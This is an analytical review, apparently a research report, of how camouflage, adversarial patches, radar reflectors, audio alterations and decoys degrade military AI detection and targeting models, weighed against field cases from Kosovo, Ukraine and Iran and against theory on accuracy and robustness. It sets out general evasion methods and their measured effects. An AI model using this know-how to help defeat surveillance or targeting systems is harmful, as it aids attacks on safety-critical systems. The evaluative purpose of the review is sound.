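Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle can still work when the camera moves to the side, unlike a decal on one flat panel. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, note that earlier camouflage of this kind tends to fail when the light or viewpoint changes. Their method builds a three-dimensional model of a vehicle from photographs and separates the colour of its surface from the light falling on it. It then looks for the viewing conditions in which the camouflage works worst and improves the camouflage for them. They report that the detector's average precision was 6.56 per cent lower than with the best rival method in digital tests, and 6.12 per cent lower in physical ones.

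Those figures measure improvement over other attacks, not how often a vehicle goes undetected, and the work concerns driving scenes. It still matters for surveillance because attackers are now trying to reduce their patterns' sensitivity to changing conditions, the weakness that made the desert patches fail. An evaluator can't assume from a failure in 2022 that a pattern designed in 2026 would also fail.

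### Why laboratory results shrink outdoors

A drone's camera misses much of the detail in a calculated pattern. The decal in Shrestha and colleagues' study was two metres wide, and each pixel of the image they designed it for covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal filled a square about 36 pixels on each side. Any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average. As the drone climbs, the decal fills fewer pixels and more of the pattern is lost.

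The same decal also has to work on many vehicles and from many positions. To measure how much this requirement reduces success, Shrestha and colleagues chose 24 pictures and calculated a separate decal for each, keeping the colours printable. All 24 succeeded. A single printable decal that they designed for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. A digital demonstration may use a pattern fitted to the image shown, but an army cannot change the pattern on its lorries for each frame of an enemy's video.

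Printing has a less consistent effect. The team's printer produced colours about 46 per cent less vivid than the software had assumed. When the team repeated the comparison with the printable palette, the attack was stronger on three of the six fixed-label segmentation models, although duller colours would be expected to weaken it. It was weaker on two of the four detectors and on a model that takes written descriptions. The team tested whether the number of colours or their vividness explained these results, and neither did.

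Finally, people cannot place a patch outdoors as exactly as a tester can on a computer. Du and colleagues found that strips laid around a car beat a roof patch in simulation, cutting confidence by 81 per cent compared with 71 per cent for the roof patch, but did worse in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their position relative to the car and its background, so small placement errors spoil it, while a roof patch stays in the same place on the car. This is plausible, though neither study tested it. The results also show that testers who rely on digital tests can misjudge which attack to prepare for, as well as how strong it will be.

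### One exposure every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an excellent patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. Suppose the patch hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for good software to reconstruct its path. On the same assumptions, the vehicle has about a 5 per cent chance of going unseen for ten seconds (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times) and almost no chance of staying hidden for a minute.

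The calculation treats errors in different frames as uncorrelated, an assumption stated in a note in the study. Errors in neighbouring frames are probably correlated, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from nearly the same place in the same light. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The outdoor evidence supports this. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the effect varied with the car and with whether it stood in sun or shade, and neither changes from one frame to the next. Shrestha and colleagues calculated their margins of error by vehicle instead of by picture because repeated views of a parked vehicle are not independent. In their physical test, a single camera position accounted for nearly all of the small average drop in confidence.

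A simple model shows how much this matters. It assumes that the patch still works 99 per cent of the time, but that each success or failure lasts for a fixed period before the next outcome is drawn at random.

| Each success or failure lasts | Average time from one exposure to the next | Chance of staying hidden for five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | Practically zero |
| One second | 100 seconds | 5% |
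| Ten seconds | About 17 minutes | 74% |

The detector finds the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames in every row. In the last row, those frames come in ten-second bursts many minutes apart, so a vehicle that crosses the area in five minutes will usually cross undetected. The periods are invented, because none of these studies measured how long a patch keeps working on continuous video, but the 3.3 seconds should be read as the most favourable case for the defender.

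Isolated detections may also be less useful than the argument supposes. Independent errors expose a vehicle often, but mostly in single detections, which tracking software often ignores because shadows and rocks produce them too. Suppose the software divides the video into blocks of ten frames and reports a vehicle only after three detections in a block. If errors were independent, a vehicle that is detected in 1 per cent of frames would meet that requirement about once every 49 minutes, whereas a burst of detections would meet it at once.

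The broader conclusion, that patches will struggle to hide a moving vehicle, may still be right for other reasons. None of the outdoor tests came near a 99 per cent success rate. Correlated errors can also help the defender, because a drone that climbs or circles to the side may leave the conditions in which the patch works and then detect the vehicle in many consecutive frames. Looking again from a different position should therefore help more than watching for longer from the same one. A buyer should ask a supplier how many complete passes failed to detect the vehicle, because a percentage of missed frames could come from brief gaps in detection or from whole passes in which the vehicle was never detected.

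### Radar and intercepted speech

All the patch tests used ordinary colour images. A thermal camera records heat, so a printed colour pattern may have no effect on it, and an attacker would have to change how much heat the surface gives off. The results above therefore don't show how well patch attacks would work against thermal cameras.

Radar images need different methods. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. They trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in a public dataset, whose makers had pasted radar images of the vehicles onto larger backgrounds. Adding a simulated reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect.

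The team then retrained the detector on images with reflectors, and the score recovered to 56 per cent. This shows that developers can train away a trick once they know about it, but not that the retrained detector is robust, because the team did not test it against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker might use larger reflectors, or several, which the team expected could hide a scene completely. They also give no score for the retrained detector on images without reflectors. A stronger objection to the tactic, which the team raise themselves, is that a cluster of bright spots attracts attention and the defender may send a camera to look. They left aside transmitters that insert false objects into a radar image, because these exploit the radar itself and would fool a human analyst as well. All the attacks on radar classifiers that they found in the research literature were digital.

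For intercepted speech, by contrast, the crude methods reduced accuracy the most. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of altering recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. A model that identifies speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on the original recordings.

| Alteration | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise, inaudible to people | 70% |
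| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate means recording the sound at fewer points per second. A reduction of just 10 per cent did significant harm, and listeners did not notice. The calculated noise required detailed knowledge of a model and stopped working once the sound had passed through a microphone and a radio. The comparison is a little unfair, because the noise was designed for software that transcribes speech, and the team tested it on software that identifies speakers. Noise designed to fool speaker identification might have done better. The team also cites a later attack, FAKEBOB, which requires only the model's outputs and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests through loudspeakers, although typically in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

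A lower sampling rate can also occur without any intention to deceive, because radios and recorders differ in sampling rate. A model that fails on such a small change could therefore fail on an ally's equipment too, and testers who use recordings from a single device would miss the problem.

All the RAND experiments tested concealment. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so the study's reassuring conclusions do not extend to them. A decoy can succeed by being conspicuous, so it doesn't have to escape notice in every frame. The study explains that decoys would matter in its scenario because analysts confirm each detection, and enough false ones would occupy them until they stopped using the system. A test of decoys would therefore have to count the analysts' hours as well as the model's errors.

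## Checking the tests against war and exercises

In a test, the tester can record what the model reported about every vehicle. In war, outsiders usually see only the result, such as a missile hitting a wooden launcher, and have to work out whether a person watching drone video, a conventional sensor such as a radar, or a trained model mistook it for a real one. Only mistakes by trained models bear directly on the claim that predictive models are brittle. The other cases are still useful because they show what enemies attempt and how often it fools people, who are the alternative to the model.

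### People who took decoys for targets

The 1999 air war over Kosovo is a baseline from before armed forces had such models. NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet to stay clear of anti-aircraft fire. Serbian troops built fake guns from logs and old truck wheels and stretched plastic sheeting over a river to imitate a bridge. In September 1999 NATO claimed hits on 93 tanks and 153 armoured personnel carriers. The following May, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in Newsweek that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks and 18 carriers.

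The investigators' tank count was about 15 per cent of NATO's, but decoys explain only part of the gap. Crews also miss, two pilots may claim the same tank, and NATO officers argued that the Serbs had towed wrecks away. NATO wanted to show that its campaign had worked, while Newsweek was reporting what it called a cover-up. We therefore can't calculate from the Kosovo counts how often decoys fool people. But the counts show that trained crews and analysts could overcount badly against an enemy with cheap decoys, so a model that also overcounts is not necessarily worse than the people it replaces.

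Ukraine has used similar props against Russia. In August 2022 John Hudson of the Washington Post reported that wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones spotted the replicas and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Hudson's sources were American and Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing the success. If the number is right, the replicas fooled whoever chose the targets, most likely a person looking at drone video.

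Deceivers seldom see how their victims react. An article in War on the Rocks, an online strategy journal, describes an exception near the Ukrainian town of Pokrovsk in January 2025. The author, then serving at a command post there, did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a particular trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, the author radioed for help while pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three people leaving a bunker to search the trench. Their search showed both that the false call had worked and who held the position.

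The evidence from a better-known battle is weaker. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded voices. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked from an unexpected direction and took a trench. The victory doesn't show that the voices worked, because an attack entirely by robots was a surprise in itself.

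### Decoy drones and the price of an interceptor

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its air attacks on Ukraine. They are made of foam or wood, and each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back to its source. This makes the drone look enough like an armed Shahed on radar for defenders to treat it as a threat. These decoys made up half of some waves, according to press reports cited in the War on the Rocks article. Its author now runs a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial interest in their reputation, but the practice itself is well documented.

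If defenders fired at every drone in such a wave, half of their shots would go to unarmed ones, a precision of 50 per cent. But a shot at a decoy does not prove that anyone believed it was armed. Suppose a defender thinks a drone has an even chance of being armed, and that an armed one would do $2 million of damage. The expected damage from holding fire is then $1 million, so it makes sense to fire a $500,000 interceptor even though the drone may well be a foam decoy. In that case the decoy works by keeping the defender unsure, which is ambiguity-increasing deception, and it can work even if neither the radar nor any software makes a confident mistake.

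Whether decoys pay for themselves depends on what the enemy spends on them. The table uses the War on the Rocks author's prices.

| Decoy | Price of the decoy | What the enemy may spend on it | Price of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone | Under $10,000 | Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Unarmed drone | Under $10,000 | Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
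| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile | $216,717 (2021) |
| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Mass-produced attack drone | $400, without explosives or special sensors |

Cheap interceptors and attack drones have removed much of the decoy's price advantage. An inflatable tank now costs at least 25 times as much as the drone that may hit it. It can still be worth buying if it saves a real tank or draws attention away from a real advance. But a count of missiles wasted on decoys in 2022 is a poor guide to how decoys will perform against an army with thousands of small drones.

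### Trained models in the field

The clearest case of people beating a trained detector comes from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on what a DARPA official told him. For six days engineers trained a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to approach the sensor from a distance and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who disguised himself as a fir tree.

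The official was describing his own agency's failure, so he had little reason to exaggerate it, although no published data support the story. The Marines only had to guess that the model had learned how people look when they walk, which took no calculation or copy of the model. A human guard would probably have noticed a moving cardboard box. The case supports the claim that models can fail where people would not, at least for one experimental detector with six days of training data. It is weaker evidence about the failure rate. Even if all eight attempts were independent, the true detection rate could be as high as 31 per cent by the formula Shrestha and colleagues used for their model vehicles, and the two Marines in the box made only one attempt between them.

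Russia's use of tyres is harder to interpret. In 2023 satellite pictures showed bombers at a Russian air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were a crude shield against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, linked them to image matching, in which a weapon or program compares its camera images with stored pictures of the target. Tyres break up an aircraft's outline, and Moore cited them as an example of a simple change that makes a plane hard for computer vision to recognise.

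Moore was in a position to know how such software behaves, but she released no test results. Some missile seekers also match images by fixed rules rather than with a trained model. The tyres show that Russia was willing to try a cheap countermeasure, but it is unknown whether they ever saved a bomber.

The same is true of a newer Russian measure. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, relays a November report by the Moscow Times that Russian troops had parked pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns next to them, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. According to Russian military bloggers, Ukraine was attacking supply convoys with Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by machine vision. UNN thinks the mannequins are probably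 meant to fool these drones but says there are no reliable data on whether they work. A mannequin could just as easily fool a human pilot watching a small screen.

A Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground comes closest to a battle in which deception defeated AI. Singer and Graham's article in Defense One describes how the Blue force fired at night on what it took to be the Red force's artillery. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops, which misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue's fire also gave away the positions of its own guns. When exercise control halted the action, Blue had lost more than half its fire units.

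The winning commander gave this account, and it suits an army whose doctrine treats enemy AI as a target. Singer and Graham give no date for the exercise. Judging the AI's part in the result would require knowing how many decoys the software labelled as guns, how many real guns it found, and how Blue would have done with human analysts alone. The exercise does show a danger of false detections that laboratory tests leave out. A side that fires at a decoy wastes ammunition and also reveals where it is firing from.

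### What outsiders cannot observe

Armies don't publish what their classifiers decide. The War on the Rocks article makes this point about its own proposals. A camera recorded how people reacted to the false radio call, but the effect of decoys on automated classifiers remains a hypothesis. Showing that a decoy fooled a model would require the model's label and confidence for that object, and a record of what the operator did next. Without those, a strike on a decoy may have resulted from a wrong label, a correct label that the operator overruled, or a decision to hit everything in the area.

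The events that become public are also a biased sample. A decoy that the model rejected leaves no crater to photograph, and a launcher that it missed may never be noticed. A military that was fooled has reason to conceal its mistake. The deceiver may boast about a success to raise morale or sell equipment, or hide it so that the trick keeps working. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a failure rate by counting news reports, and the small number of confirmed cases is not evidence that such failures are rare.

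According to the War on the Rocks article, a new decoy should work until the enemy has collected confirmed examples and retrained its models. Outsiders don't know how long this takes, though the article suggests it is probably a short time. A decoy's success in one month may therefore be weak evidence that it will work in the next.

### Maven's figures and the Minab strike

The most useful public figures for a model in service come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that, in this data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

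These figures are at least two years old, and the developers may have improved the models since. They also cover only ordinary errors, and an enemy's efforts to deceive the models would add more. Weather alone cut Maven's accuracy by at least half, which suggests that an enemy might not need sophisticated methods. But the comparison with analysts leaves out speed, and an army that lacks analysts may prefer a 60 per cent chance of a correct label to an image that nobody looks at.

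Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets on his front because all of them are camouflaged. He sells semi-autonomous drones, so the admission is against his commercial interest, but he gave no counts. The Maven data, which the article presents as confirmation, support his claim only weakly, because poor visibility and deliberate camouflage are different problems and a model might handle one but not the other.

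Deadly targeting errors can also occur without deception. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, over 100 of them children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

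Members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the school as a target. Reporting since then points to old data that people had failed to correct. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over many years. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

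Iran had not disguised anything. The wall was visible from space and the school had its own website. Even a model that resisted decoys perfectly would have made no difference if the coordinates came from the old list. AI might have helped in a different way, by comparing old and new satellite pictures of the site, but Albergotti reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a check. The sources should be read with some caution, because people who built or ran the targeting system may prefer to blame a database. AI may also have contributed indirectly. Maven produced hundreds of target coordinates on the first day, and Albergotti's more immediate worry is that human reviewers can't keep up with lists that grow so fast.

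A second case without any alleged deception involves AI more directly. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system drew on intercepted signals and public sources. An evaluator reviewing past failures should record the cause of each one separately, because stale data, a bad inference and a successful decoy need different fixes.

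### Hamas and the failure to predict an attack

All the cases so far concern identifying or locating objects. In threat assessment, the most discussed recent failure came before the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Hamas had spent years giving the impression that it did not want another war. It stayed out of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group, in 2022 and May 2023, and it sought more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. From 2020, it also joined other groups in drills that rehearsed raids and hostage-taking, and posted videos of them. On the day of the attack, its drones disabled cameras and communication towers along the border.

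Israeli surveillance had collected much of the evidence of the coming attack. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training. Their commanders believed Hamas was deterred and lacked the ability to carry out such a plan, and interpreted the reports accordingly.

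This is misleading deception aimed at people. It resembles the conditioning that Simpson described, because repeated drills made preparations for an attack look routine. But nobody has shown publicly that a forecasting model learned to treat the drills as normal and therefore failed to raise an alarm. The best-known Israeli AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, produce lists of targets rather than predict attacks. Israel may have had forecasting software whose output remains secret. On the public evidence, October 2023 shows that conditioning can work against an intelligence service with excellent sensors, but its effect on predictive models remains untested in war.

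The US-led coalition had exploited the same weakness in 1991. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), by two teachers at the US Army War College, describes how the coalition used inflatable decoys, false radio traffic and landing rehearsals to convince Saddam Hussein that the attack would come at Kuwait's coast. Iraqi observers noticed fuel convoys and new tents to the west, where the main attack was forming, but Iraqi leaders dismissed these as exercises or routine rotations. In both wars, better detection would have given more evidence to people who had already decided what it meant. A forecasting model might have weighed the evidence differently, or it might have made the same mistake because its developers had trained it on the commanders' assumptions.

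One experiment did compare software with people at recognising feints. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes RAID, which used game theory to estimate whether an enemy move was a trick, taking into account what the enemy would give up and gain by it. Players acting as the enemy attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the human staff identified three.

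The difference is too small to mean anything, as the paper acknowledges. With only nine feints, detecting four is compatible with a true detection rate from 14 to 79 per cent. A proper comparison would also count false alarms, because software that called every move a feint would have caught all nine. The experiment didn't test hidden forces, since the software had full information about where everyone was. Even so, both the software and the staff missed more than half of the feints.

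### Does AI favour those who hide or those who seek?

These cases bear on a wider dispute about whether AI helps the side searching for forces more than the side hiding them. American commanders have long predicted that the searching side would win. In 1996 Gen. Ronald Fogelman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, expected that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes him in a review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book in which Edward Geist argues the opposite.

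Lin also sets out the seekers' current case, which concerns nuclear weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms-control negotiator, argues that sensors are becoming so widespread, and the analysis of their data so powerful, that mobile missiles and submarines may no longer be safe from detection. Paul Bracken expects a further gain from combining many kinds of sensor, and James Johnson thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile launchers faster and cheaper. Others add that software could learn how an enemy routinely disperses its launchers, which would narrow the search area.

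One of Geist's two main objections is that some of the data will be false, through error or enemy action. To use such data, an analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount. More data can't supply that theory, because it may be false too. If the theory is wrong, the software's conclusions will be worse than they would have been with no theory.

His other objection is that combining reports can take too much computing time. Suppose three sensors each record ten objects, and the software has to decide which detections are of the same object. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match the second sensor's list to the first's, and for each of those, another 10! ways to match the third's, which makes about 13 trillion combinations. For two sensors, efficient methods find the best match without trying every possibility. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method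 is fast in every case. Adding sensors therefore makes the calculation larger, even though it helps rule out some false pictures of the battlefield.

Lin admires the book but points out two limits to this argument. It applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be much easier. Software can also often find a near-best answer in far less time. The designer then has to be confident that the simplifying assumptions hold, and an enemy with plenty of decoys will try to break them. The enemy may fail, because arranging decoys in the hardest pattern requires knowing roughly how the software works. The computing argument therefore shows that seekers are not guaranteed to succeed, but not that they will usually fail. The objection about false data seems stronger, because faster computers don't solve that problem.

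Geist also expects hiders to adapt, as bomber crews adapted to radar by flying low and dropping metal strips that confused it. The hider knows his own forces better than the seeker does and can test countermeasures on them in private, which AI could help him do. In War on the Rocks in 2019, Geist and Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate a deception to make the enemy's information as unreliable as possible. They thought AI might help hiders at least as much as it helps seekers.

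*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report published in January 2026, is more cautious. Burdette and six co-authors accept that AI will make it easier to find enemy forces by quickly combining data from many sensors. They conclude that better hiding "could help offset" this and keep the contest between hiding and finding open, provided that armed forces invest in deception (key findings, reproduced by Homeland Security Newswire). The methods they have in mind include swarms of decoys, false radio traffic, and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. Geist is one of the co-authors, so the report does not independently confirm his view, and it describes its assessment as preliminary.

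The war in Ukraine offers evidence both that surveillance exposes movement and that deception can still work. Small Wars Journal quotes Gen. Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, describing a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front in which everything is visible and movement is deadly. Yet in August 2024 Ukraine assembled a force large enough to invade Russia's Kursk region and took Russia completely by surprise. Ukraine told only a few senior officers about the plan, moved units under the pretext of training, and encouraged the belief that it was too weak to attack. Drones had made vehicles near the front easy to find, but Russian commanders still misjudged what the movements meant.

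The two sides disagree partly because they define success differently. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The enemy's chance of finding all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. That is too low for a nuclear first strike, because a single surviving launcher can retaliate. In a conventional campaign, the same enemy would do very well, finding 47 or 48 launchers on average. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for nuclear forces, and a hider in a conventional war needs much better deception to gain the same protection.

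## Finding out whether optimising for precision made things worse

NATO overcounted the Serbian tanks it had destroyed in 1999 without any model to mislead it, so a model that mistakes decoys for launchers may be failing for reasons that have nothing to do with its tuning. Blaming the tuning takes a comparison between models that are otherwise alike. Researchers have made that comparison for small changes to pixels. For decoys and camouflage the evidence is less direct, so one has to work out how tuning could do harm and then look for signs that it did. (Critics also object that predictable systems teach the enemy how to beat them, but that is a separate complaint.)

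### Decoys change the proportions

Suppose a drone records 1,000 objects, 50 of them launchers. A model finds 45 of the launchers (90 per cent) and raises about five false alarms on the other 950 objects (0.5 per cent), so its precision is about 90 per cent. The enemy then sets out 100 decoys, and the model mistakes 80 of them for launchers. It still finds the same 45 launchers, so recall does not change, but it now raises about 130 alarms and its precision falls to about 35 per cent.

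Requiring stronger evidence before the model raises an alarm helps little if decoys and real launchers get similar scores, because a stricter threshold then removes both.

| Situation | Launchers found | Decoys accepted | Other false alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 45 | 0 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 decoys | 45 | 80 | 5 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 decoys, stricter threshold | 25 | 40 | 1 | 38% | 50% |

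In the last row, the commander misses 20 more launchers and gains about three percentage points of precision. To get back to 90 per cent precision, the model would have to accept launchers at 18 times the rate it accepts decoys, but the stricter threshold raised that ratio only from 1.125 to 1.25. At the original recall, a ratio of 18 means accepting at most five of the 100 decoys, even if nothing else set off an alarm.

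Engineers already know a milder version of this problem. If π is the share of objects that are real targets, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate on everything else, then precision equals πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that a change in π alone changes precision, even though R and F stay the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a civilian example. One detector averaged 95.5 per cent precision on two datasets in which most items were genuine. On a dataset in which about one item in ten was genuine, its precision was 18.3 per cent, close to the 17.7 per cent the formula predicted.

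Decoys reduce precision by more than the rarity of launchers alone would. If the enemy had added 100 ordinary lorries, precision would have dropped by less than one percentage point. The 100 decoys also raise F from 0.5 per cent to about 8 per cent, because they are much harder to reject than lorries. Correcting a test score for the rarity of launchers therefore does not account for decoys.

Even without an enemy, adjusting for how rare a target is can leave a model's performance overestimated. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a model that detects waves beneath the sea surface in satellite radar images. After adjusting for how rare the waves were, its developers estimated 93 per cent precision at 83 per cent recall. In deployment, the model achieved 79 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall. Waves were more common in the deployment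 images than the adjustment had assumed, which should have raised precision, so something else had also changed.

Any model that accepts 80 of the 100 decoys leads to the same loss, however its developers tuned it. Tuning is to blame only if it made the model accept more decoys. Developers whose test data contained no decoys had no way to notice the problem. If they had included good decoys and then optimised for precision, they would have pushed the model towards telling decoys from real targets. In this example, the data is more at fault than the choice of precision as the score.

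### High accuracy from weak cues

There is also a mathematical argument that pursuing accuracy can itself make a model fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that sorts objects into two classes using one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue is right 95 per cent of the time. Each weak cue is a number that tends to be very slightly higher for one class than the other, but varies so much at random that it is barely better than a coin toss.

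Averaging the 10,000 weak cues gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time even if each cue is right only 51.2 per cent of the time, because most of the random variation cancels out. Training for accuracy therefore produces a model that relies on the weak cues, since the strong cue alone is right only 95 per cent of the time. But an attacker can make the average wrong 99.9 per cent of the time by shifting every weak cue towards the wrong class by only 6 per cent of its standard deviation. A shift that small barely affects the strong cue.

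Tsipras and colleagues proved that no model can avoid the problem on data of this kind. Any model with 99 per cent clean accuracy makes only one error in 100 cases. The strong cue is wrong in five of those cases, so the model's answer can match it in at most one of the five. An attacker then shifts the weak cues in the other 95 cases until each object resembles one whose strong cue is wrong. The strong cue is right in these 95 cases, but the model's answer will still match it at most one time in five. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 per cent, since one fifth of 95 is 19.

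If δ is the error rate on clean data and p is the reliability of the strong cue, accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p). When p is 95 per cent, a model with 96 per cent clean accuracy would score at most 76 per cent under attack. A model that used only the strong cue would score 95 per cent with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained one simple type of model on this same invented data, changing only the goal of the training. The model trained for ordinary accuracy scored over 99 per cent on clean data and under 1 per cent under attack. The model trained for accuracy under attack scored 95 per cent in both cases, which is the accuracy the strong cue gives on its own. Because only the goal changed, optimising for the clean score did cause the fragility in this setting.

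The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a surveillance system. The strong cue must be imperfect, and the attacker must be able to shift all the weak cues at once and in the right direction. An enemy who can paint a lorry but can't alter the video feed controls only some of the cues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states the theorem for certain distributions of data, so the theorem doesn't show that every accurate model is fragile.

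Making a model robust may also reduce its accuracy less when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that training networks against attacks improved accuracy on unaltered pictures of handwritten digits when they had few training pictures, but lowered it when they had many. Armies often have few images of an enemy's launchers, so they might benefit too, although the improvement was smaller for photographs than for digits.

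### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures don't overlap in the way the theorem requires. They searched four public collections for the closest pictures with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the closest pair of training pictures with different labels was 0.212 apart. The attacks researchers usually test on this set change each pixel by at most 0.031. In the other three collections, the smallest distance was also well above the size of the usual attacks, once the team set aside a handful of duplicates and noisy pictures.

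Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker can move a picture by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. A classifier that chooses the nearest class is therefore right every time, with or without the attack.

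Both theorems can be true because they concern different data. Tsipras and colleagues let the cues vary without limit, so some members of one class look exactly like members of the other. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes, but they measured it only on the pictures they had, and building their classifier would require knowing every possible member of each class. Their theorem therefore proves that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't give a practical way to train it.

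Yang and colleagues' own networks still showed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and zero under attack, while the most robust version of the network scored 84.7 and 52.3 per cent. The researchers blame the training methods, because the robust networks did far better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the importance of the quantity of training data. If this is right, scarce military data could make robust training harder, which weakens the hope raised by the results on handwritten digits.

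The reply by Yang and colleagues is weakest against decoys, which are built to look like the real thing. If a decoy and a launcher look identical to a thermal camera, no classifier that uses only that camera can label both correctly, however well trained it is. The reply is stronger for a calculated pattern on a real launcher, because a well-trained model could still find the launcher's shape. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that small pixel changes are only a small part of the possible attacks.

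Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have measured more carefully how much accuracy is lost in practice when models are trained to resist attacks, but the theoretical dispute continues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with 186 that had been trained to resist attacks. Among pairs with exactly the same network design, the robust model's accuracy on unaltered images was on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the test. Even when looser matches were included, only two robust models beat their baselines, both by less than half a point. Bunzel used published scores rather than retraining the models, so some of the difference may come from other details of the training. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

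*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, training against attacks lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some versions of its problem and not at all in others. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes one published bound to the narrow set of classifiers allowed in the bound's proof. Some developers claim to have avoided this loss of accuracy, as in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). A trade-off is common in practice, but a supplier can't cite a general law as proof that it is unavoidable.

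### Weak cues in radar images

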